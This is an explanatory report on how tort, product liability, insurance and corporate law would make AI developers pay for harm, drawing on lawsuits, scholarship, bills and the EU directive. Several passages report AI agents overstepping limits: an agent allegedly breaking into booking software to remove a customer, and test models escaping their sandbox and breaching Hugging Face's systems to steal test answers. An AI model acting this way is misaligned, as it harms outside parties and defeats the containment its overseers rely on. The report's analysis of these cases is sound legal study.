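# How liability for AI developers would interact with product liability, insurance requirements and corporate law

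## How liability is meant to make an AI company careful

Liability for AI developers is the legal duty of companies that build AI models to pay for the harm those models cause. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Product liability, insurance and corporate law shape how it works in practice. Much of the interest in liability comes from people who worry about very large accidents and hope that a company that expects to pay for one will spend money to prevent it.

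A developer is the company that trains and controls an AI model, a deployer is a business that uses the model in its own product or operations, and a user is the person who gives the resulting system a task. The system can harm someone who has had no dealings with any of them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes a small case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and made room by removing another customer, who had presumably never dealt with any of the three.

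### Tort law

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). American tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures can amend it.

The most general claim in tort law is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

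van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm gets out through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. A trial over that accident would be largely about the containment: what precautions other laboratories use, and whether this one fell short. Courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and they sometimes treat the breach of a protective statute as conclusive.

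Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Both harms come from abnormally dangerous activities, which stay highly risky even when people do them carefully. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in much the same way. Courts probably will not, at least for now. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

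A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore the victim to their position before the injury and include money for pain and suffering where that applies. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. The company normally pays even when one careless engineer made the mistake, because employers are liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work.

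### What product liability, insurance and corporate law add

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for injuries that defective products cause. The plaintiff has to show a defect, roughly a flaw that makes the product unacceptably dangerous, but often need not show that the company was careless. That could help a victim who can't see what the developer did. But it might not help at all, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, as Ramakrishnan notes, and an accident with a model that the developer uses only internally involves no sale.

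When a developer has liability insurance, it pays a premium and the insurer pays damages up to a limit. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* connects early resistance to the sale of such policies with an old worry that they defeat the purpose of liability. If the insurer can observe a precaution and lowers the premium accordingly, the developer still gains by taking it, a point that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies to frontier AI. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

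Corporate law determines whose money is available to pay damages. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested, a rule called limited liability. If the damages from an accident exceed the company's assets, victims may therefore go partly unpaid. Corporate law also determines who inside the company decides on precautions and to whom its directors owe their duties.

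### The deterrence argument

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) rests much of the economic case for liability on deterrence, because compensation alone would be a poor reason to keep a tort system. On several estimates, lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and ordinary accident insurance compensates people far more cheaply. The deterrence argument seems to suit AI well. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes the danger from frontier models as a negative externality, a cost that falls on outsiders, and liability as the way to make the developer bear that cost.

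In the simplest model, a company chooses an amount x to spend on care. An accident would cause harm h, and its probability p(x) falls as x rises. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected loss. The best level of care minimizes this sum, so a precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If the company must pay h whenever the accident happens, its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. It therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society, and no official has to tell it which precautions to use.

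In an example with invented figures, a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $200bn of harm. A precaution, perhaps stricter testing and containment, would cost $300m a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss from $2bn a year to $1bn. That saves society $700m a year more than the precaution costs, and a company that would have to pay for the accident in full would take it.

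The choice of liability rule changes the company's calculation but not its decision about whether to take a precaution, as long as courts applying negligence would consider that precaution part of reasonable care.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Company's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $300m |
| Strict liability | $2bn | $1.3bn |
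| Negligence | $2bn | $300m |

A company gains more from being careful under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. But negligence is harder for courts to apply. They must work out what the best precaution was and whether the company took it, while under strict liability they need only establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, a company gains nothing from a safety technique that no court would think to require, however well it works. Courts can also set the wrong standard or misjudge what the company did, and Shavell notes that such errors may lead to too much care as well as too little. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows quite what reasonable care requires.

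The two rules also differ in who bears the $1bn of expected harm that remains each year after the precaution. Under strict liability the developer pays for it, and so considers it when deciding whether and how widely to release the model. Under negligence the victims bear it, so a careful developer has too little reason to limit or forgo the release, and this problem grows with the remaining harm.

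All of this assumes that the company would pay for the full harm, that victims would trace the harm to it and sue, that it would have the money, and that it knows all this when it decides how much care to take. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds to the formula q, the chance of a suit once harm has happened, and y, the company's assets. The company then minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below one, or the assets are below the harm, the company takes less care than it should.

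Full payment is already doubtful for some harms. Courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, such as revenue a business loses when its property is undamaged. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that election interference using AI is unlikely to give anyone a claim, and judges sometimes find ways to limit liability that they consider enormous. Suppose that half of the $200bn loss in the illustrative accident is pure economic loss that courts won't compensate. The precaution then saves the company $500m a year in expected damages, which still exceeds its $300m cost, but the margin falls from $700m to $200m.

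Victims also have to identify the developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose it was. Even if the victim knows which model was used, the developer has the evidence about how it was tested, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) identifies the opacity of many laboratories' safety practices as an obstacle to establishing liability after harm. Courts do not always need that evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor, pointed out to Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software.

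If victims can recover the whole $200bn, the illustrative precaution pays for itself only when the chance of a successful suit is above 30%. If they can recover only half, the chance has to be above 60%. These discounts multiply, so several modest gaps in the law can together make a precaution unprofitable even when no single gap would. One textbook remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance of escaping liability, so that a company held liable half the time owes double. For the illustrative accident that means $400bn, which would deter only a company that could pay it.

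The simple model assumes that a company knows what liability it faces. As Weil stresses, the expectation of liability shapes a company's conduct. An award that comes as a surprise years later has no effect on the original decision. At present, companies have little on which to base their expectations. In August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT, but most viable tort claims settle before judgment. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to teenagers, which leaves other developers without a verdict to learn from.

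A company may also know the law but misjudge the danger. If the managers in the illustrative example think the yearly chance of the accident is 0.1% and that the precaution would halve it, they expect the precaution to save $100m, so they refuse to spend $300m on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues also fear a selection effect, in which the companies most eager to release models are those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally.

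Liability may even discourage companies from learning about the risks of their models. An internal study that documents a risk can become the plaintiff's best evidence, so a developer under a negligence rule has some reason not to commission it. Ramakrishnan argues that no adjustment of liability rules can adequately cure this perverse effect, which he finds disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. In an earlier article, he, van der Merwe and Anderljung were somewhat more hopeful about partial remedies. Legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or could replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a company has less to fear from its own records because it must pay regardless of how careful it was.

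### Liability after the event, regulation before it

A regulator could instead order the company to take the precaution. It would set a standard in advance, check compliance, and punish a breach even if no one was harmed. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

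Liability has an advantage over regulation where companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and Weil thinks this is clearly the case for frontier AI. He believes regulators are good at making firms adopt established safety practices but bad at making them search for new ones, which he considers the greater need because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. He accepts that negligence liability has the same weakness, which is partly why he argues for strict liability. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts examine conduct only after harm has happened, whereas inspectors must examine it all the time. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine conduct more closely for the same reason.

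Developers may escape suit or be unable to pay damages. Both are reasons to order precautions directly rather than rely on liability, and both matter greatly for a catastrophe. Any developer that can pay $300m a year can comply with an order to adopt the illustrative precaution, but the threat of a $200bn judgment has its full force only if the developer could pay that much.

Most risky industries are subject to both liability and regulation, and Shavell's 1983 model explains why that is usually sensible. The regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability. But if suits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small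 enough, no company does more than the standard requires, and adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

The United States has so far had little AI regulation for liability to supplement. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 experts in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years and placed mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising options. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Ramakrishnan still calls the regulation of model development "anemic", which leaves tort law to govern most model development by default.

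Scholars disagree about whether that is tolerable. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, and see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation where it falls short. Both accept that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly. Weil's case therefore depends on strengthening it, with punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. If those changes fail, regulation is the better way to prevent the largest accidents, by the same economic reasoning that supports liability for ordinary ones.

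## When an AI model is a product, and when it is defective

Product liability could make up for some of the weakness of negligence without a new statute, because a plaintiff can sometimes win without proving that the developer was careless. But it covers only defective products, and neither "product" nor "defect" fits an AI model easily. Judges developed both concepts for things like cars and water heaters, which are designed part by part and change little after they leave the factory.

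### Products, services and information

American courts often start from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Its third edition (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

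Someone who provides a service, such as a surgeon, is normally liable only for negligence. Strict liability suits manufacturers better because they make many identical units, can spread the cost of injuries over the price of all of them, and know far more than buyers about how they were made. All of this is true of AI developers, but most of them sell access to a model rather than the model itself. The user sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, and the company can change the model overnight. American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, according to Lanphear, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, though some recent decisions have treated it as a product. A model that people download, or one inside a car, looks more like a product.

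Information is also hard to classify as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product even if the paper and binding are. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

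A chatbot's answer about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but an AI agent that wipes a hospital's records while tidying up files is more like a broken tool. The objection that information is not a product therefore weakens as AI systems spend more of their time taking actions instead of answering questions. This helps the victims of the larger accidents that agents could cause.

### Defects in something nobody wrote line by line

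The Restatement recognises defects of manufacturing, design and warning. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. Liability for this kind of defect is truly strict, because the maker pays even if it took all possible care. Copies of a model are identical, so a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense would be something like a corrupted file or a wrong setting on one server.

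A plaintiff might argue, more boldly, that the account a developer publishes of how its model should behave is the intended design, and that any harmful departure from it is a manufacturing defect. If a court agreed, developers would be strictly liable for a large share of accidents. They would reply that nobody designs a model's behaviour directly. Engineers choose the data, the training method and the safeguards, and training then sets billions of numerical values that no one wrote or can fully interpret. On this view, bad behaviour that appears in every copy is a matter of design rather than manufacture. A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI may test this argument. The plaintiff alleges that its chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images, and her complaint includes a manufacturing defect claim, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability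 Against AI Companies*.

Courts use two tests for defective design, and states differ over which they prefer. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's supreme court favoured this test in 2015. California allows it only where everyday experience tells jurors how safe the product should be. Jurors know, for example, that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but not how its frame should hold up in an unusual collision.

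Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, make a consumer-expectations argument against ChatGPT. But few people have settled expectations about how an agent will behave on the third day of an unsupervised task. Expectations also fall as failures become familiar. Someone who has read for years that chatbots invent facts can hardly claim to be surprised when one does, so a developer may gain as much from lowering expectations as from making the model safer.

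Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The third Restatement also requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, a change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

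For an AI system, the alternative design might be different training data, more training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on the output, or a rule that a person must approve an agent's riskier actions. An expert can test a filter fairly cheaply by adding it and rerunning the same conversation. Retraining a frontier model costs more than almost any injured person could spend, and the new model might behave worse in other ways. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to challenge the features around a model rather than the model itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for the defence, lists feasible alternative design and causation among the traditional principles that still limit these claims.

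The risk-utility test is part of strict liability law, but it works much like negligence. In the illustrative example, a model without the $300m precaution is defective because the precaution prevents more harm than it costs. A model with the precaution is not defective unless the plaintiff can find another worthwhile change, so the developer's expected costs are the same as under negligence. The consumer-expectations test could come closer to true strict liability, because a jury may decide that a catastrophe violated everyone's expectations without considering what a better design would have cost.

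A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Warnings appeal to developers because they are cheap, but they protect only people who receive them and can act on them, not a stranger whose computer an AI agent damages. A company also need not warn of risks that nobody could have foreseen, which gives it another reason not to examine too closely what its model can do.

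A plaintiff who cannot identify the flaw may still succeed under the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes are unlikely. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine for negligence. The plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety. Victims would then spend less on working out what went wrong inside the model, which even its developer may not know.

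### A chatbot user who comes to harm

The best-known ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He became attached to several characters from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before and after they ran the company.

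The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service and that its output was speech, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only whether Garcia would have a case if she could prove them.

On the product question, Conway separated the app from what the characters said. Earlier courts had rejected product claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books because the alleged harm came from ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Garcia complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about design. She said the app did not confirm users' ages, had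 no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This line is easy to draw for an age check but hard for a language model, because the model's design consists largely of what it tends to say. If a developer could have trained its model to stop a conversation about suicide but did not, that omission is a choice about both design and content. Conway did not have to resolve this, because Garcia had alleged enough defects that were easier to classify.

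Conway also left the speech question open, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that point because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* takes the opposite view and notes that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most tort claims over chatbot output, including negligence claims. The First Amendment would be a much less natural defence for an agent that damages a computer.

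Conway also allowed the negligence claim. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it owes them a duty of care. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged both the risk and the control. This reasoning does not depend on whether the app is a product.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four others in January 2026, before a jury heard it. The ruling is one trial judge's early reading of Florida law and binds no other court. Arnold & Porter describes product status as still an open question after the ruling. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope".

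The main rulings of 2026 against OpenAI have been procedural. In February, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from around the state, including the Raines'. There are twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In April, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a related case went through the state courts, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. The plaintiff's lawyers, Hagens Berman, quote the judge as saying that federal courts frequently handle product liability questions about new technology, but he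 did not say how he would answer them.

AI companies still dispute that their models are products. In May, Google argued in a case over a man's suicide that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Plaintiffs do not always need to prove that the software is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to those features. To prepare for a similar ruling, the Raines allege defective design and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint*. Other torts, such as defamation, cover harmful information directly. Claims Journal's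 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports a July ruling that let a man sue Google over false statements its AI had made about him.

Causation may be the greater obstacle for these plaintiffs, because many things contribute to a suicide. Still, even an uncertain threat of liability may persuade a company to add age checks, parental controls and better responses to users in crisis, because these precautions are mostly cheap and remove the easiest arguments against the company.

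### A bill in Congress and a directive in Europe

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill proposed by US senators Durbin and Hawley, would settle by statute that AI systems are products under US law. It would let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. It contains no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Lanphear points out that the single category of "defective condition" leaves courts to work out what counts as a defect in software.

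The bill would nevertheless help plaintiffs. A system that violated an applicable safety law would automatically be defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Courts could infer a defect when the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Lanphear doubts that this would be easy to apply, because a large model's ordinary behaviour depends on its training, safeguards, setting and prompt. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. Deployers would sometimes be liable in place of developers, and states could still pass stronger laws.

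The bill would also cover suits over harm that happened before it was enacted. This could compensate past victims, but it could have influenced companies' past decisions only if they expected it. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's own computers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove fault.

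The directive also eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to do so, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies can rebut all of these presumptions.

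A developer still escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence may well cover a frontier model with an ability that no existing test could have revealed. But the standard is what science could have discovered rather than what the developer knew, so a developer cannot qualify for the defence by declining to run existing tests.

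The directive defines products broadly, but only natural persons can claim under it. They can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. They cannot recover for property they use exclusively for professional purposes or for data they use professionally.

### A criminal who uses a model to build a weapon

Suppose a criminal uses a model's help to make a chemical weapon and kills strangers with it. The model did what the criminal wanted, and no warning would have stopped him. Because the criminal is the consumer, the consumer-expectations test fits this case poorly unless a court considers what bystanders would expect. The victims' best argument is probably that, under the risk-utility test, the model should have refused, and better refusal training or a filter was a reasonable alternative design.

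The developer could argue that it only supplied information, that the criminal's own decision caused the deaths, or that he could have learned the same things from a textbook. The textbook argument weakens as models become able to troubleshoot particular experiments. The argument about the criminal's decision is also weaker than it looks, because a defendant remains liable if the risk of that kind of crime is what made its conduct negligent. Developers that test their models for help with weapons would struggle to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable. But if the criminal downloaded the model and removed its safeguards, the developer could also raise the standard defence that he had substantially changed the product.

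Courts are already considering a less extreme version. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, several people sued OpenAI. One *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow disputes any free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

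*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives some guidance on liability for speech. A federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. An AI company that trains its model to refuse requests for such help has good evidence that it intended the opposite. Refusal training would therefore strengthen a developer's defence if a crime happens, as well as making the crime less likely.

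### An unreleased model that breaks into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in a software store inside the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so to steal the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model used only internally, and a smaller part to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

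OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone, which would probably defeat a product liability claim. The Restatement applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. Many states allow injured bystanders to sue, but someone must still have put the product on the market. If a car maker's prototype breaks through a test-track fence and hits a house, the homeowner sues for negligence. Hugging Face might point to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version involved ran in OpenAI's own test with safeguards off, and a customer would not have received it that way.

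Other incidents that summer also happened outside ordinary commercial use, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. If companies do not release their most capable models, product liability will not apply to the models that may be most dangerous.

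The AI LEAD bill might fill this gap. Its definition of a developer includes a company that designs an AI system for its own commercial use, so a sale may not be necessary. Under the European directive, a company has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. It is uncertain whether an internal test counts as putting a model into service, but Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

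Negligence is the most promising claim under existing American law. According to an article in Lawfare, the general duty of care covers careless development and storage of a model as well as careless release. OpenAI's own technical report would give a plaintiff useful evidence. Its agents had used the same software store to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised it and caused an outage in early July. The report also concludes that guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. A plaintiff could argue that the company had notice of the danger and an available precaution. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the test and that nobody knew of the flaw through which its models escaped. Anthropic's position might be harder to defend, because its models reached the internet through a configuration error while their instructions told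 them that everything around them was simulated.

A plaintiff might prefer a theory that requires no proof of carelessness. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that OpenAI would have been automatically liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. But a model is not an employee. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some hacking victims to sue, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether it covers a company whose AI agent acted on its own. The statute punishes intentional access, and no person at OpenAI decided to break in.

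A federal appeals court made a related point in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. According to an article on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that the agent "is a tool, not a person" under the statute, and that the user who gave the agent its task was the person who accessed Amazon's site. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was both developer and user, so it could not attribute the access to a customer, but it could still argue that it never intended the access.

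Even with good evidence of negligence, Hugging Face would have had to show a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. Copying data leaves the original intact, so if the main costs of such a breach are investigators, lawyers and lost working time, a court may regard them as purely financial.

### Losses that are only financial

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. If an explosion destroys a shop, the owner can recover the shop's value and the profits it would have made, but a nearby shop that loses business only because the street is closed usually recovers nothing. Similarly, under product liability law, a business whose machine breaks down and injures nobody normally has to rely on its contract with the seller.

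California's supreme court applied the general rule in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers, and the court held that they could not recover the lost income by suing the gas company for negligence.

Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no natural limit. When a port closes, shipping lines lose money, and so do factories waiting for parts, the factories' workers and the cafés where those workers eat. Businesses can also protect themselves through contracts and insurance. Economists add that much of this loss is a transfer. If a shop has to close and its customers buy from another one nearby, society loses much less than the first shop does, and making the defendant pay for every lost sale would lead people to take too much care.

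The argument about transfers is weak for a catastrophe. If an AI-driven attack shuts down payments across a country, customers cannot simply go to another shop nearby. Much of the lost output is a real loss to society, but the rule still excludes it. In a pandemic that began with an engineered virus, the families of the dead could try to sue, but a restaurant that had to close for a year probably could not. The rule would also exclude wages lost at an undamaged factory during a power cut and falls in share prices. Damage to data is a borderline case because American courts disagree about whether data is property.

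The choice of law can therefore determine whether a precaution is worth its cost to the developer. The figures below divide the illustrative $200bn loss into parts and assume that every victim with a valid claim sues and wins.

| Kind of loss (illustrative figures) | Amount | US tort law | AI LEAD bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | $20bn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to individuals' own property | $10bn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
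| Damage to business property | $70bn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purely financial loss | $100bn | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Total recoverable | $200bn | $100bn | $200bn | $30bn |
| Yearly saving in expected damages from the $300m precaution | | $500m | $1bn | $150m |

Under the European directive alone, the precaution costs the developer twice what it saves. National negligence laws also cover some of the losses the directive leaves out, and French law allows recovery of financial losses more readily than most. The figure for the AI LEAD bill may be too high. The bill counts financial injury as harm, but its sponsors' summary lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as plaintiffs, so a business might have to rely on a government to sue.

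American courts have made exceptions. In 1985, New Jersey's supreme court allowed an airline to seek compensation from a railway after a chemical accident forced the airline to evacuate its terminal, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular business. A company whose systems a model attacks directly might fit such an exception, but the thousands of businesses that depend on that company probably would not. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty of care to cover financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. That would help Hugging Face, whose intruder acted as a human hacker does. It would do less for the victims of an accident that doesn't resemble a crime, such as a model crashing a power grid while trying to run it efficiently. Legislation is the more likely remedy for those losses. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a precedent by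 letting people recover profits lost to an oil spill even if the oil never touched their property.

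## Strict liability for catastrophes beside product liability

Product liability probably does not cover the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold it to anyone. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither a sale nor a defect. If courts or legislatures applied it to frontier AI development, the victims of a catastrophe could recover damages without proving that the developer did anything wrong.

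### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Many states use the factors in the second Restatement of Torts (1977), which the judge weighs together:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is unsuitable for it
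- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The third Restatement (2010) has a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Value to the community is no longer a factor.

Courts apply the doctrine sparingly, mostly to things like explosives, poisonous gas and toxic waste. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner spent nearly $1m on the clean-up. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling of the tank car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. On this reasoning, strict liability is for risks that care cannot remove, where the best response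 may be to do less of the activity or do it somewhere else.

Product liability, though called "strict", is much less strict than liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution and its model still causes a catastrophe. If developing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity, the developer has to pay for the harm. Under product liability's risk-utility test for defects, it owes nothing unless the plaintiff can identify a better design.

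But the doctrine covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their kittens. Washington's supreme court denied strict liability because frightening mink is not one of the risks that make people consider blasting dangerous. If frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it could kill many people, the doctrine would not cover a chatbot's false statement about someone's criminal record. The third Restatement also excludes people who approach the activity to get some benefit from it, so the doctrine mainly protects strangers and might not cover a chatbot's own users.

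### Whether frontier AI qualifies

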